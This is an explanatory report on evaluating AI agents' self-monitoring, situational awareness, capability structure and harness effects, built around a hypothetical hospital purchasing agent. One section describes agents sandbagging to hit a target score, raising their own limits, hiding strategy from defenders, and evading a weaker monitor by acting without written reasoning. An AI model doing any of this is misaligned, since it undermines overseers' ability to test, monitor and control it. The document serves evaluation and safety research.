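The agent in the third row is badly overconfident, but it always gives higher confidence to the jobs it completes than to the ones it fails. A manager with a record of past jobs could learn that "90%" from this agent means failure. Others can therefore often correct for an agent's poor calibration, but no rescaling can help if the agent gives every job the same number. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), agents' confidence also consistently exceeded their success rate but was still useful for ranking.

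### Predicting success

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) describes three experiments on models' predictions of their own success. In the first, models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. More capable Claude models did better on both measures, but more capable GPT and Llama models did not.

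In the second experiment, a model received nine offers of work in turn, earning $1 for each task it accepted and solved and losing $1 for each it accepted and failed. Barkan and colleagues chose tasks so that the model could solve half of them. Accepting every offer would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only the tasks it could solve would earn 50 cents per offer. Across 512 such sequences, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned by the fifth offer to accept only about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many offers and earned roughly nothing.

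Sonnet had become more cautious, which let it benefit from its existing ability to tell which tasks it could solve. That ability had not improved, as measured by AUROC. The models' choices were also approximately rational given the probabilities they stated, so the main fault lay in those estimates.

In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 real software problems and estimated their chance of success again after each use of a tool. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Models that reasoned at length before answering predicted their success no better than the others. The newest models in these experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may be more or less overconfident.

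Long tasks also make it harder to say what a confidence estimate should refer to. Suppose the purchasing agent is 95% confident in each of 20 steps, and gets 95% of such steps right. If errors occur independently, it will complete the job only 36% of the time. If the errors all fall in the same few runs, it could complete the job nearly 95% of the time. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that errors tend to cluster because each step builds on the agent's earlier output. Good calibration on single steps therefore reveals little about the whole run, so a tester has to ask the agent directly how likely it is to complete the task.

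In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured self-monitoring in five open-weight models on three sets of hard research questions, including BrowseComp. At the end of a run, the agents' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on the model's word probabilities exceeded 0.60, and all were still below 0.70 when the run was 90% complete.

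Li and colleagues' proposed explanation is that agents keep changing direction. On BrowseComp, 87% of runs contained at least one detectable change, and the average was 8.5 per run. In one run, an agent looking for a headmaster who became an ambassador started at 70% confidence, dropped to 55% as it tried different searches, and rose to 95% after finding the right man. Its early ratings applied to searches it later abandoned. Confidence predicted the outcome much better after the last change of direction, which supports this explanation.

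Li and colleagues recommend letting a run finish and restarting it if the final confidence is low. That works for research questions, where a failed run wastes only time and money. But the purchasing agent could send a wrong order long before its last step, so the hospital would need a check before each irreversible action.

### Noticing errors

Agents recognise their failures less well in programming. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 difficult software repairs. A second agent running the same model estimated the chance of success, before the attempt or after reading the finished repair. In another version, the second agent had to look for bugs before estimating.

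| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate after ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Seeing the finished work did not make any of the models better at predicting whether it was right. With 100 tasks, the differences in AUROC could be due to chance, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair reassures the reviewer. In one case, a repair that failed was a small, sensible change to make a program fetch an extra piece of information. An ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of being right. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25%, after reading further and finding that another part of the program would still leave that information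 out.

Telling the models to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all of them, but lower confidence alone does not show better error detection. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on successful repairs and 12 on failed ones, so the instruction only made it less confident overall. Rescaling its original estimates gave far better calibration. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points on successes and 18 on failures, and Claude's by 8 and 16, which suggests that those two models found some real faults.

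The contrast with Li and colleagues' research questions is probably due to the tasks. An agent that has found the headmaster can check him against every clue, whereas Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers could read the code but not run it. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that running code reduces agents' overconfidence, while searching the web increases it. A program's output gives definite feedback, but a web page can support a wrong conclusion.

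The hospital could measure error detection more directly by planting mistakes in 50 of 100 draft orders. It would have to count false alarms as well as detected errors, because an agent that flags 45 of the faulty orders but also 40 of the correct ones is poor at telling them apart.

### Stopping and asking for help

An agent can recognise a problem and still respond badly, so *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) measures recognition and response separately. In one test, the agent estimates the probability that a task can properly be completed, for 32 blocked retail tasks and 32 feasible counterparts. The estimate does not count as evidence of what the agent would do while working on the task.

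Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested requests for help without asking models for a confidence estimate. The method comes from research on animals, which cannot describe their uncertainty but can decline a difficult trial. In the Delegate Game, a model sees how often a teammate has answered questions correctly, then chooses whether to answer each new question or pass it to the teammate. A model that can sense its own uncertainty should give the teammate the questions it would get wrong.

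The model might also hand the teammate questions that merely look hard. Ackerman removed the influence of features such as topic, length and human ratings of difficulty, then measured how strongly the model's choices still tracked its own earlier results. The best of 17 models scored only 0.3, where 1 is a perfect relationship. Newer models generally did better, but only Claude Sonnet 3.5 used the teammate well enough to beat both its own score and the teammate's, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two sets of questions.

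Some of the weakness reflected a tendency to answer rather than defer. OpenAI's models were nearly always biased towards answering, and some models did not readily defer even to a teammate with a perfect record. A model that detects its own uncertainty can therefore still score low in this game if it tends to answer anyway.

### Do reports about internal states reflect those states?

A language model is trained on many human descriptions of doubt, intention and surprise, so it can produce a convincing account of its own thinking whether or not the account is true. Researchers test such accounts by changing something inside the model and checking whether its report changes.

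In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) measured a model's monitoring of itself by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Lindsey recorded the activations produced by a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a pattern associated with bread. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought", added the pattern to its activations and asked whether it detected anything. To succeed, the model had to report the injection before mentioning the word, and it had to identify the concept.

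Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the best strength and location for the injection. Without an injection, Anthropic's released models made no false claims in 100 trials. Injecting the same patterns did not make Opus say yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree cannot explain its result. But the ability depended heavily on the question. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, two of 50 replies suggested it had recognised the injection.

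A second experiment is closer to an agent's ordinary work. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Opus's reply and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. Opus usually called the word an accident. But when Lindsey had also injected the activation pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the reply, Opus tended to accept the word as intentional. The visible text was the same in both cases, so the model must have drawn on its earlier internal state.

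Some of the disagreement in this field is about definitions. Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The model's report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, and the model must not infer the state from its own earlier output. The model must also represent the state as its own before reporting it, which Lindsey's experiments do not directly show. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) requires much less, counting a model that correctly infers its own temperature, the setting for how random its output is, as a minimal case of introspection.

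Replications on other models have confirmed part of Lindsey's result. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large open models. At the best location, Qwen detected an injection 54% of the time and Llama 32%, with no false detections in a few dozen control trials. The models named the right concept at most 14% of the time. Three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", whatever the injected concept was. The models seem to detect that something is unusual and then make up what it is.

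Even the evidence for detection is weaker than these rates suggest. At many injection locations, Qwen was just as likely to say that another model had received a thought as to say that it had received one itself. At one of the better locations, it claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of trials. Lederman and Mahowald still found more yes answers to the real question than to any of the odd questions at the better locations. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that a bias towards yes explained all the apparent detection in a much smaller Llama model. Yet the same model could pick out which of ten sentences had received an injection up to 88% of the time, which a bias towards yes cannot explain.

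Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise the separate objection that a model might detect that its state is unusual without detecting that anyone has tampered with its activations. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Two open models that had passed the original test often called these prompts injected thoughts. Even when offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models could not tell these prompts from real injections.

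Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not establish that models monitor their own states. They argue that a simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold could be just as accurate without representing the state as such. This is a fair objection to calling the ability self-awareness, but it matters less under a functional definition, since a mechanism that reliably detected unusual states would be useful regardless of how it worked. The models' detection is unreliable, though, and the experiments test it on artificial injections, not on the mistakes an agent makes in ordinary tasks such as ordering gloves.

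*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) looked inside Gemma 3 27B to find what produces the reports. It traced detection to one group of internal features that respond to injections and suppress a second group, which otherwise produces the answer "no". The model lacked this ability before it was trained to be an assistant. That training also seems to hide the ability, since detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% when the researchers removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. False claims also rose, from zero to 7.3%.

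A model's denial is therefore weak evidence about its internal state. The newest experiment, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), supports this using a pattern associated with pain. The pattern changed the model's behaviour and could still be detected where the model formed its answer. Yet the model's rate of mentioning it almost never exceeded the rate in matched controls, and the largest excess was 2.2 percentage points. After training, the model could name the state without error.

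Training models to report more is not a complete solution. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that simple training can teach a model to give right answers about an internal state without drawing on that state. The purchasing agent might learn to say "I'm unsure" about every dialysis product, which would often be correct but would not reflect any actual uncertainty. A tester can check for this by altering the internal state while keeping the text the same. If the report does not change, it does not come from that state.

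Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answers without asking it to report on itself. The model sees a question it has answered before, but not its answer, and is told that the answer was wrong. To choose a different one, it has to work out what it would have said. Because models sometimes change their answers for no reason, Ackerman compared the results with a version in which the earlier answer had been "lost in transmission". Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but at best about half as often as they should have. For GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, neither random guessing nor deliberately choosing unlikely answers could explain the increase. This is modest evidence that some models can anticipate their own answers.

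### Knowing its own situation

Situational awareness is the ability to discover and use facts about oneself and one's circumstances. A model may have memorised the answers to direct questions about itself, so *MISR* (Fronsdal and Lindner, 2024) instead uses tasks that require an agent to use such facts. In one, the agent must solve a long series of arithmetic problems but may send only a few messages. A file in its working environment sets that limit, so the agent must realise that the limit applies to it, find the file and raise the limit. Other tasks involve a calculator program with a bug, or a round of peer review in which generous reviewers receive better scores in return.

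Harder versions gave fewer hints, and no model passed the hardest ones, even in the best of ten attempts. To find out why, Fronsdal and Lindner also gave agents the arithmetic alone, which the leading models usually completed. When given the full task with explicit instructions to change the file, these models succeeded about half the time. Fronsdal and Lindner attribute the low scores to poor self-reasoning. The result with explicit instructions suggests that the agents also had some trouble making the change itself.

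Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong et al., 2025) continued this line of work. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of the field, the models failed DeepMind's situational-awareness tasks, and the tests were reasonably valid. This makes the result more informative than most, but only about the models of that time. Agents have since improved so much at long tasks that neither set of failures reliably shows what current systems can do.

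The same review, from October 2026, finds the evidence on situational awareness more contested than on any other property it examines. Some studies show models describing their own training or recognising when someone is evaluating them. However, a model that recognises a public benchmark may just remember it. Scores on the Situational Awareness Dataset, a 2024 set of questions, also rise with scores on a general knowledge test, so the dataset may partly measure general ability. The review mainly criticises studies for mixing up calibration, memorisation, consistent behaviour and self-knowledge, without tests that could tell them apart.

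### Why the ability cuts both ways

A purchasing agent that knows where it is likely to fail can ask for help before it orders the wrong filters. The same knowledge also helps an agent that is working against its overseers or for a criminal. Barkan and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack, in which one failed action can alert the defenders. An agent that can predict the failure will avoid that action and stay hidden longer.

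Accurate self-prediction would also help an agent sandbag, which means deliberately performing below its ability in a test. Suppose an agent can solve 60 of 100 questions, believes it can solve 90 and wants to score exactly 50. It tries 50 of the 90 and gives wrong answers to the rest. If the 60 it can solve are all among the 90, it will get about 33 right. Barkan and colleagues argue that current overconfidence would cause large shortfalls of this kind, which testers could probably detect. A better-calibrated agent would score closer to its target, so testers would lose this sign of sandbagging.

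An agent that knows its situation has still more room for strategy. In *MISR*, an agent earns full marks for raising its own message limit, but a purchasing agent that found and raised its own spending limit would be breaking the hospital's rules. Fronsdal and Lindner also tested whether an agent could hide such reasoning from a weaker model that read what it wrote. The monitor missed only 1.7% of cases in which the agent reasoned about changing its own settings. But when the agent had to act without writing any reasoning, it evaded the monitor and kept 40–60% of its unmonitored performance.

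The hospital can encourage useful self-monitoring while withholding some information that would help an agent evade control. It can tell the agent how often it has succeeded at each kind of job, so that it asks for help when it needs it, but not which orders a manager will check. An agent with good situational awareness might still work out the pattern of checks from its records, so the hospital would do better to pick some of the orders it checks at random.

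## Are these several abilities or one?

Separate tests of analysis, planning, learning and self-monitoring are worth running only if their results can differ. If every agent that plans better also compares quotes better, learns faster and catches more of its own mistakes, the hospital could choose a purchasing agent by one overall score, and the separate categories in the Singapore and DeepMind frameworks would add little. Defining the abilities separately cannot settle whether this is so, because comparing two quotes and scheduling three orders are different activities, yet one underlying ability could determine how well an agent does both.

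### Finding a common factor

Researchers often look for underlying abilities with factor analysis, a statistical method that psychologists developed to study human test scores. It starts from the correlations between tests, which range from −1 to 1. The correlation is near 1 if models that do well on one test also do well on the other, and near 0 if results on one don't help predict results on the other. When many tests correlate, factor analysis looks for a few hidden scores, called factors, that would reproduce the pattern. A test's loading on a factor measures how closely the two rise and fall together. If a test has a loading of 0.8 on the only factor, that factor accounts for 64% (0.8 squared) of the variation among models on that test.

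Researchers name each factor themselves, based on which tests load on it, and the name may or may not describe it well.

Burnell, Hao and colleagues made the first such study of language models in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). They analysed the results of 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, labelled reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting the next piece of ordinary text). Together the factors accounted for 82% of the variation in results. They were partly related, with a correlation of 0.51 between reasoning and comprehension.

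The statistical fit was poor because there were so few models, although a second method better suited to small samples produced much the same factors. The factor labels also didn't match every test. A test the researchers had classed as domain knowledge loaded almost entirely on the reasoning factor, while two tests of deductive reasoning loaded on it only weakly.

Larger studies have since found a single factor. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Ilić and Gignac (2024) studied many more models and found one general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found one factor that accounted for 75%. These studies used different models and tests, and the number of factors found depends on both.

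### One index from many benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes an overall score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks. Most models have results on only some of them, so Epoch AI uses models tested on two benchmarks to work out which is harder. It can then compare a model tested on only one of the two with a model tested on only the other.

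Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses the educational-testing formula described earlier. The formula predicts a model's score on a benchmark from the model's capability, the benchmark's difficulty and a slope for how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. Epoch AI estimates all three together from the benchmark results, then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI's index has no maximum score, and in theory a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. At its launch, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. The index may give a low score to a specialised model that excels in its own field, and may overrate a model whose developer optimised it for particular benchmarks.

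The formula also converts an index score back into expected benchmark scores. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. A hypothetical model at 170 should score 88% on WeirdML and 99% on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI would hardly separate models at that level.

The formula gives each model a single capability figure, so it would produce an overall score even if the abilities behind the benchmarks were unrelated. The evidence for a general ability is that this one figure predicts the real scores well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a very good match between predicted and real scores, then examines what the figure doesn't explain. It uses principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis that finds the weighted sums of scores that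 capture the most variation.

The largest component captured about half the variation, and all the benchmarks that contributed most to it had positive weights. Only one other component stood out from random noise, and it barely did. Models that ranked high on it were good at agent tasks, such as operating a computer, but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness".

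Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant component. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Both worlds would produce similar benchmark scores. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had focused on coding agents and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

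The difference matters for safety testing. In a deep world, a high index would give some assurance that an agent also monitors itself well, but in a contingent world, an ability that developers rarely train or test could lag far behind the index. Learning and self-monitoring are obvious candidates for such a lag because existing benchmarks cover them poorly.

### Rating what each task demands

Another approach examines what tasks demand instead of correlations among models. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates the demands of a question on 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities, such as logical reasoning, identifying relevant information and recognising the limits of one's knowledge. Five cover areas of knowledge, and the last two measure how unusual a question is and how long it would take a competent person.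 Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more, with worked examples at every level. A puzzle about which conclusions follow from "all A are B" and similar statements might rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other people's minds.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. Five people rated a sample and discussed their differences. Their agreed ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4o's.

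Zhou and colleagues measure each of a model's abilities by plotting its success rate against how much of that ability the questions demand, leaving out questions that demand more of any other ability. The model's ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences. Adding hundreds of very hard questions would lower the model's average score but leave its ability at about 4.3. The measure also depends only on the model's own results, whereas a factor can change when researchers add models to the analysis.

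The 18 abilities form a profile that a tester can compare with the demands of a new task. In a simplified example from the paper, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because its second ability is too low, but an overall score would not show this because the system's average ability is higher than the task's average demand.

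Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models and found that knowledge depended mostly on model size. Logical and quantitative reasoning improved more in models that write out long reasoning before they answer, including some small ones. This is evidence against a single ability, although these models differed in other ways too.

The ratings also predict success on individual questions. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict success from the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. The predictions' average AUROC, the measure used earlier for agents' confidence, was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for new benchmarks, where 0.5 is no better than chance. A language model trained to predict success from the text of the question did as well on familiar tasks but worse on new ones. On new benchmarks, the accuracy of predictions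 from the ratings fell most for reasoning models, which are the most like today's agents.

Zhou and colleagues' 18 scales predict success well, but this does not show that there are 18 abilities, since they found that six of the scales predict it about as well as the full set. The most relevant test would compare the scales with a single rating of overall difficulty, but their main comparisons are with predictors that use the question's text and with the model's average score. None of the scales is for planning, and few of the questions require an agent to act and adapt. The study dates from early 2025, so it covers none of the current models. The method is therefore a promising way to separate parts of analysis and self-monitoring, but it has not yet separated either from planning.

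### Scoring the parts of a security agent

Khurana and Jain (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 21 works on computer security, give each system separate scores from 1 to 5 for planning, reasoning, tool use, memory, perception and reflection. The five best performers across all stages of security work scored above 3 on both planning and reasoning. Systems with high scores for tool use but low scores for planning did badly, often getting stuck on one part of a job.

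The important skills also varied by task. Having a wide range of tools and remembering what they had already tried mattered more than deep reflection when agents mapped a target network. Reasoning was most strongly linked to success when they traced the cause of a fault.

However, Khurana and Jain assigned their scores by reading published papers and matching each design to a written description, not by testing the agents. A system gets 1 for planning if it follows fixed prompts, 3 if it searches among options and replans after a failure, and 5 if it improves its planning methods from one task to the next. The scores therefore describe how developers built the agents, and an agent with a replanning step may still replan badly.

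Two researchers did the initial scoring, with GPT-4.1 suggesting relevant passages. Their agreement was good, though Khurana and Jain call the figures provisional. A deeper problem, which agreement does not fix, is that the papers contained both the designs and the results. If a paper credited a system's success to a clever planner, the system was more likely to get a high planning score. The 21 works also used different tasks, so an agent that appears better may have had easier ones. Because the top systems scored well on both planning and reasoning, the review cannot show how much each contributed.

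### Comparing an agent with people

DeepMind's framework proposes to test each of its ten faculties directly. Burnell and colleagues set out a protocol with three stages:

1. Test the system on a broad set of tasks, each aimed at a particular ability. The tasks should be private, so that the system cannot have seen the answers in training, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Each faculty needs tasks of varied format and difficulty.
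2. Give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent the adult population with at least an upper secondary education.
3. Work out what share of the people the system outperforms on each faculty, and put the results together in a profile.

The human sample gives different tests a common scale. A score of 70% on a planning test and 70% on a memory test may represent very different levels of skill, whereas beating 70% of people means the same thing on both. But if an agent beats everyone in the sample at both planning and reasoning, the profile cannot show which ability is stronger. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving the top of their scales open. The comparison group also matters to a hospital, because an agent that plans better than most adults may still plan worse than an experienced purchasing officer.

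The ten scores are separate by design, so a profile does not by itself prove that the faculties are distinct. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need evidence linking each faculty to performance in real work. For example, they expect an agent that cannot plan to struggle with long tasks, but they present this as a reasonable theory. For decisions about a particular use, they recommend also testing the agent on the actual work.

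### When growth looks like a single ability

Correlations across models are weaker evidence for one ability than they seem, because developers tend to improve many things at once. Suppose the hospital has test results for three purchasing agents from 2024 and three from 2026:

| Agent | Year | Planning | Self-monitoring | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2024 | 15 | 35 | 25 |
| B | 2024 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
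| C | 2024 | 35 | 15 | 25 |
| D | 2026 | 65 | 85 | 75 |
| E | 2026 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| F | 2026 | 85 | 65 | 75 |

Within each year, the agents that plan better monitor themselves worse, and the correlation between planning and self-monitoring is −1. Across all six agents, the correlation is 0.81, and a single component would capture 90% of the variation. This positive correlation comes entirely from the progress between 2024 and 2026, so it does not show that the two are one ability.

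Real benchmark data have the same weakness. Epoch AI finds a median correlation of 0.73 among 17 benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. But it warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of model release dates tend to correlate more strongly. Its METR time horizon data run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Comparing only models of similar age and size would help but leave far fewer models.

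The hospital would usually choose among current agents, so the differences among the 2026 agents matter most. Agents D and F have the same average but need different safeguards. Agent F draws up good schedules but is more likely to order 600 boxes of gloves when the hospital needs 300, so someone should check its orders before they go out. Agent D is more likely to catch that mistake but more likely to order the dialysis filters too late, so a manager should approve its schedule.

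Separate scores for different kinds of work can show some of this unevenness. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model that scores 160 for mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model scoring 160 overall, but less well elsewhere. These scores cannot show whether mathematics is improving faster than software engineering, because the method scales both to rise at the pace of the general index. They also divide work by subject, so a mathematics score may combine analysis, planning and self-monitoring.

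### Changing one ability at a time

Better evidence comes from an intervention, meaning a deliberate change to a system, that alters one ability and leaves another alone. The 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues contains a rough example. It includes three small GPT-3 models and versions of the same size with instruction tuning, which is training to follow requests. The scores below are on a scale where zero is the average of all 29 models:

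| GPT-3 model, before → after tuning | Comprehension | Language modelling | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | −2.22 → −2.02 | −0.51 → −4.00 | −0.57 → −0.54 |
| Babbage | −1.38 → −1.20 | −0.14 → −1.65 | −0.57 → −0.58 |
| Curie | −0.34 → −0.19 | 0.10 → −0.99 | −0.44 → −0.49 |

Language modelling became much worse in all three, while comprehension and reasoning hardly changed. This is hard to explain if one ability controls all of these scores. But predicting ordinary text is not one of the four reasoning capabilities, and these are very weak models by current standards. The result shows that training can separate some abilities in a language model, but it doesn't show that training can separate planning from self-monitoring.

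Testers can also change the task. Khurana and Jain describe an experiment in which an agent exploited 7% of a set of software flaws without help and 87% when given a description of each flaw. The agent was evidently much better at exploiting a flaw than at finding one. Judged only by the 7% rate, it would have seemed poor at both.

The larger single-factor studies and the Epoch index support using one score to rank models on the kinds of benchmark they include, but they do not justify dropping tests of learning or self-monitoring, which those benchmarks barely cover. The case for separating analysis from planning is weaker, because none of these studies changes one ability and measures the effect on the other.

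The hospital's agents could provide a more direct test. An evaluator could give agent D extra training in planning, then test it on unfamiliar scheduling problems and on draft orders with planted mistakes. If its planning score rises from 65 to 85 while its self-monitoring score stays at 85, the two abilities may be separate, or the self-monitoring test may be too crude to detect an improvement. The evaluator should therefore also train agent F to catch mistakes and see whether its self-monitoring improves without a change in planning. If both kinds of training raise both scores, a shared ability becomes the better explanation, and one of the two tests may be unnecessary.

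## What can make an agent's test score misleading?

Suppose the hospital's purchasing agent scores 60% on a set of 50 purchasing decisions. That score could be too high because the agent found some of the answers online, or too low because the harness crashed during a few tasks. An overestimate is worse for a hospital choosing an agent, while an underestimate is worse for an evaluator trying to rule out a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks.

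### Tests that measure something else

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers say it measures. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About a fifth of the benchmarks came with no definition of what they measured. Almost half of the definitions given were of concepts that researchers define in many ways, such as harmlessness. Only 53% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

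These percentages are approximate because two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also stops at 2024 and covers only conference papers, so it leaves out many of the agent tests described above and the benchmarks that AI companies publish themselves.

One of the review's examples is AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can handle harder numbers. A test of comparing suppliers' quotes would have the same flaw if every supplier sold gloves in boxes of 100, because the agent would never have to adjust for different box sizes.

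A task can also require a skill that nobody meant to test. About a fifth of the benchmarks call for answers in a strict format, which can itself be difficult for a model. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such skills separately. The hospital could first ask its agent just to copy figures from the quotes into the order form. If the agent fails at that, its low score for comparing quotes may be a poor measure of how well it compares them.

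Giving an agent tools can change what a test measures. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a test of memory for historical events. If the system can use the internet, the test measures only its ability to search. Removing the search tool would make it a memory test again, but the score would be a poor guide to an agent that has a browser when deployed. Burnell and colleagues think designers must decide for each test whether to allow tools.

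Another way to check a benchmark's validity is to compare it with other benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* explains the two conditions that psychologists use: scores on tests of the same ability should correlate (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Epoch AI's benchmarks easily meet the first condition but only narrowly meet the second, since benchmarks in different categories correlate almost as strongly as those in the same one. Ranking models in the usual order is therefore not enough to show that a new planning benchmark measures planning.

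### The harness and the budget

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a score can depend on the harness. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) examined the problem more broadly by running nine models on nine benchmarks, with 21,730 attempts in total. Earlier results were hard to compare because four or more of these models had been tested with the same harness on only two of the nine benchmarks.

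Different models also suit different harnesses. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on websites, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use harness, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. A tester who used only one harness would have unintentionally favoured one company's models.

Newer comparisons disagree about how much the harness affects scores. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found that switching harnesses changed one Claude Opus model's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points. On the harder questions, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from a structured harness, contrary to Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on the harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a set of software repairs with a standard harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's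 own.

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models with three open-source harnesses and found score differences of no more than eight points. Only the largest difference was clearly more than chance. However, some combinations used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others. Developers charge by the token, so two harnesses can produce similar scores at very different prices.

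When choosing among agents, it matters most whether changing the harness changes their ranking. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely different harnesses agree on which models are best. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, but only 0.15 on Online Mind2Web. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.58, but even at 0.58 a ranking from one harness would be unsafe to rely on.

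An agent's score also depends on how much reasoning it is allowed, and more reasoning does not always help. In 21 of 36 comparisons by Kapoor and colleagues, a higher reasoning setting gave equal or lower accuracy. The models they tested date from 2025, and Astra did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 games at its higher settings. A tester who wants to find an agent's full ability should try several settings instead of assuming that the highest is the best.

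The EU's code of practice requires elicitation, which means getting a system to show its full ability. Signatories must use techniques at least as good as the state of the art and limit the risk of missing an ability. They must also match the harness and tools the model will have in ordinary use, and the effort that people misusing it could realistically make. A low score from a single basic harness would not meet that standard, because someone misusing the model might build a better one.

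These results strengthen the case for testing whole systems. Burnell and colleagues argue that isolating the model is becoming impractical, because developers often do not disclose how their systems work and the parts may be impossible to separate. Testing the model alone also would not show how the system people use performs. But a whole-system result can become outdated whenever the developer changes the harness, even if the model stays the same.

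The right choice of harness depends on what the tester wants to claim. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends evaluating a model with several harnesses and reporting how much the conclusions change between them. If the tester wants to evaluate a finished product, its harness is part of what the test should measure. The hospital should therefore test its purchasing agent with the harness, permissions and spending limits it will have in use. A government institute assessing whether the same model could help someone break into computer networks should try several harnesses and give the most weight to the best result.

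### Faulty scoring and leaked answers

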